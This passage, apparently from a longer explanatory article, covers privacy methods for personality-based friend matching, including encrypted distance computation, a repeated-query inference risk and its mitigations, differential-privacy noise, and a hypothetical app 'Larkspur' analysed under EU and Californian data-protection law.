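2. Ben's phone multiplies each encrypted score by -2 times his own score, then adds the results to the two sums of squares. This produces the squared distance, still encrypted.
3. Anna's phone decrypts the distance without receiving any of Ben's individual scores.

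Even the distance between two people's profiles can reveal their scores. Anna could request her distance from Ben twice, changing only her own neuroticism score from 3 to 4. If Ben's score is b, the squared distance changes by 7 - 2b, so a fall of 1 means his score is 4. By repeating this for each trait, she could work out his whole profile from six comparisons. The phones can make this harder by revealing only whether two people are close enough to match, and by limiting how often they compare profiles.

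On-device matching has other drawbacks. It uses battery power, and the company can't easily check whether the scores phones report have been falsified. The company also can't tell as easily whether matches lead to friendships, because it no longer has both people's scores.

### Adding noise

A service can also add random noise to each score before anyone else sees it. If the noise has the same variance as the scores, a questionnaire score that correlated 0.85 with the true trait will correlate only 0.60. By the calculation for squared distances, matching accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.36. The service also has to keep each user's noisy score fixed, because anyone who saw many versions could average them and recover the original.

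Differential privacy guarantees that changing a person's true score changes the probability of any particular noisy result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For one trait scored from 1 to 5, a standard method with ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The scale is only four points wide, so the result is useless for matching.

The same noise would typically move an average across 10,000 people by only about 0.06 points. Noise is therefore useful for research on groups but poorly suited to matching, which depends on differences between individuals. Removing names is no substitute for noise, since Zaman and Garimella found that a language model can still infer personal details from the remaining text.

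### An example app

A hypothetical Dublin start-up with 20 employees and annual revenue of €4 million launches a friend-matching app called Larkspur, which has 200,000 users in the EU and 50,000 in California. The first version asks for access to users' Likes and private messages, infers their Big Five scores and introduces people with similar ones.

The GDPR is the main constraint on Larkspur's use of inferred personality traits to match friends. The AI Act does not prohibit the practice, and the Digital Services Act's requirement to offer an option without profiling does not apply to such a small platform. Larkspur also falls below the revenue threshold in California's privacy law and doesn't sell data, so its Californian users may have no legal right to see their scores.

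Larkspur could not easily argue that it needs the Likes and messages to provide its service, since a questionnaire would work better. It would therefore probably need users' consent, and should let those who refuse take a questionnaire instead. Many Likes and messages also reveal politics, health or sexual orientation, so consent would have to be explicit. But Anna can't consent for her friends, whose words are in her messages too. A longer consent form would not fix this problem, which is similar to the one with Cambridge Analytica's quiz.

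A better version would give new users a questionnaire such as the BFI instead of using Likes and messages. They could leave out any trait they preferred not to share. Their phones would store the scores and compare them in encrypted form, revealing only whether two people matched. Users could see their scores, retake the test or delete everything.

Larkspur would still need a randomised trial to find out whether its matches led to more friendships than random introductions. It would need only the average for each group, so each phone could add noise to its user's answers before sending them. If similar pairs were no more likely to have become friends, Larkspur could stop collecting personality scores.
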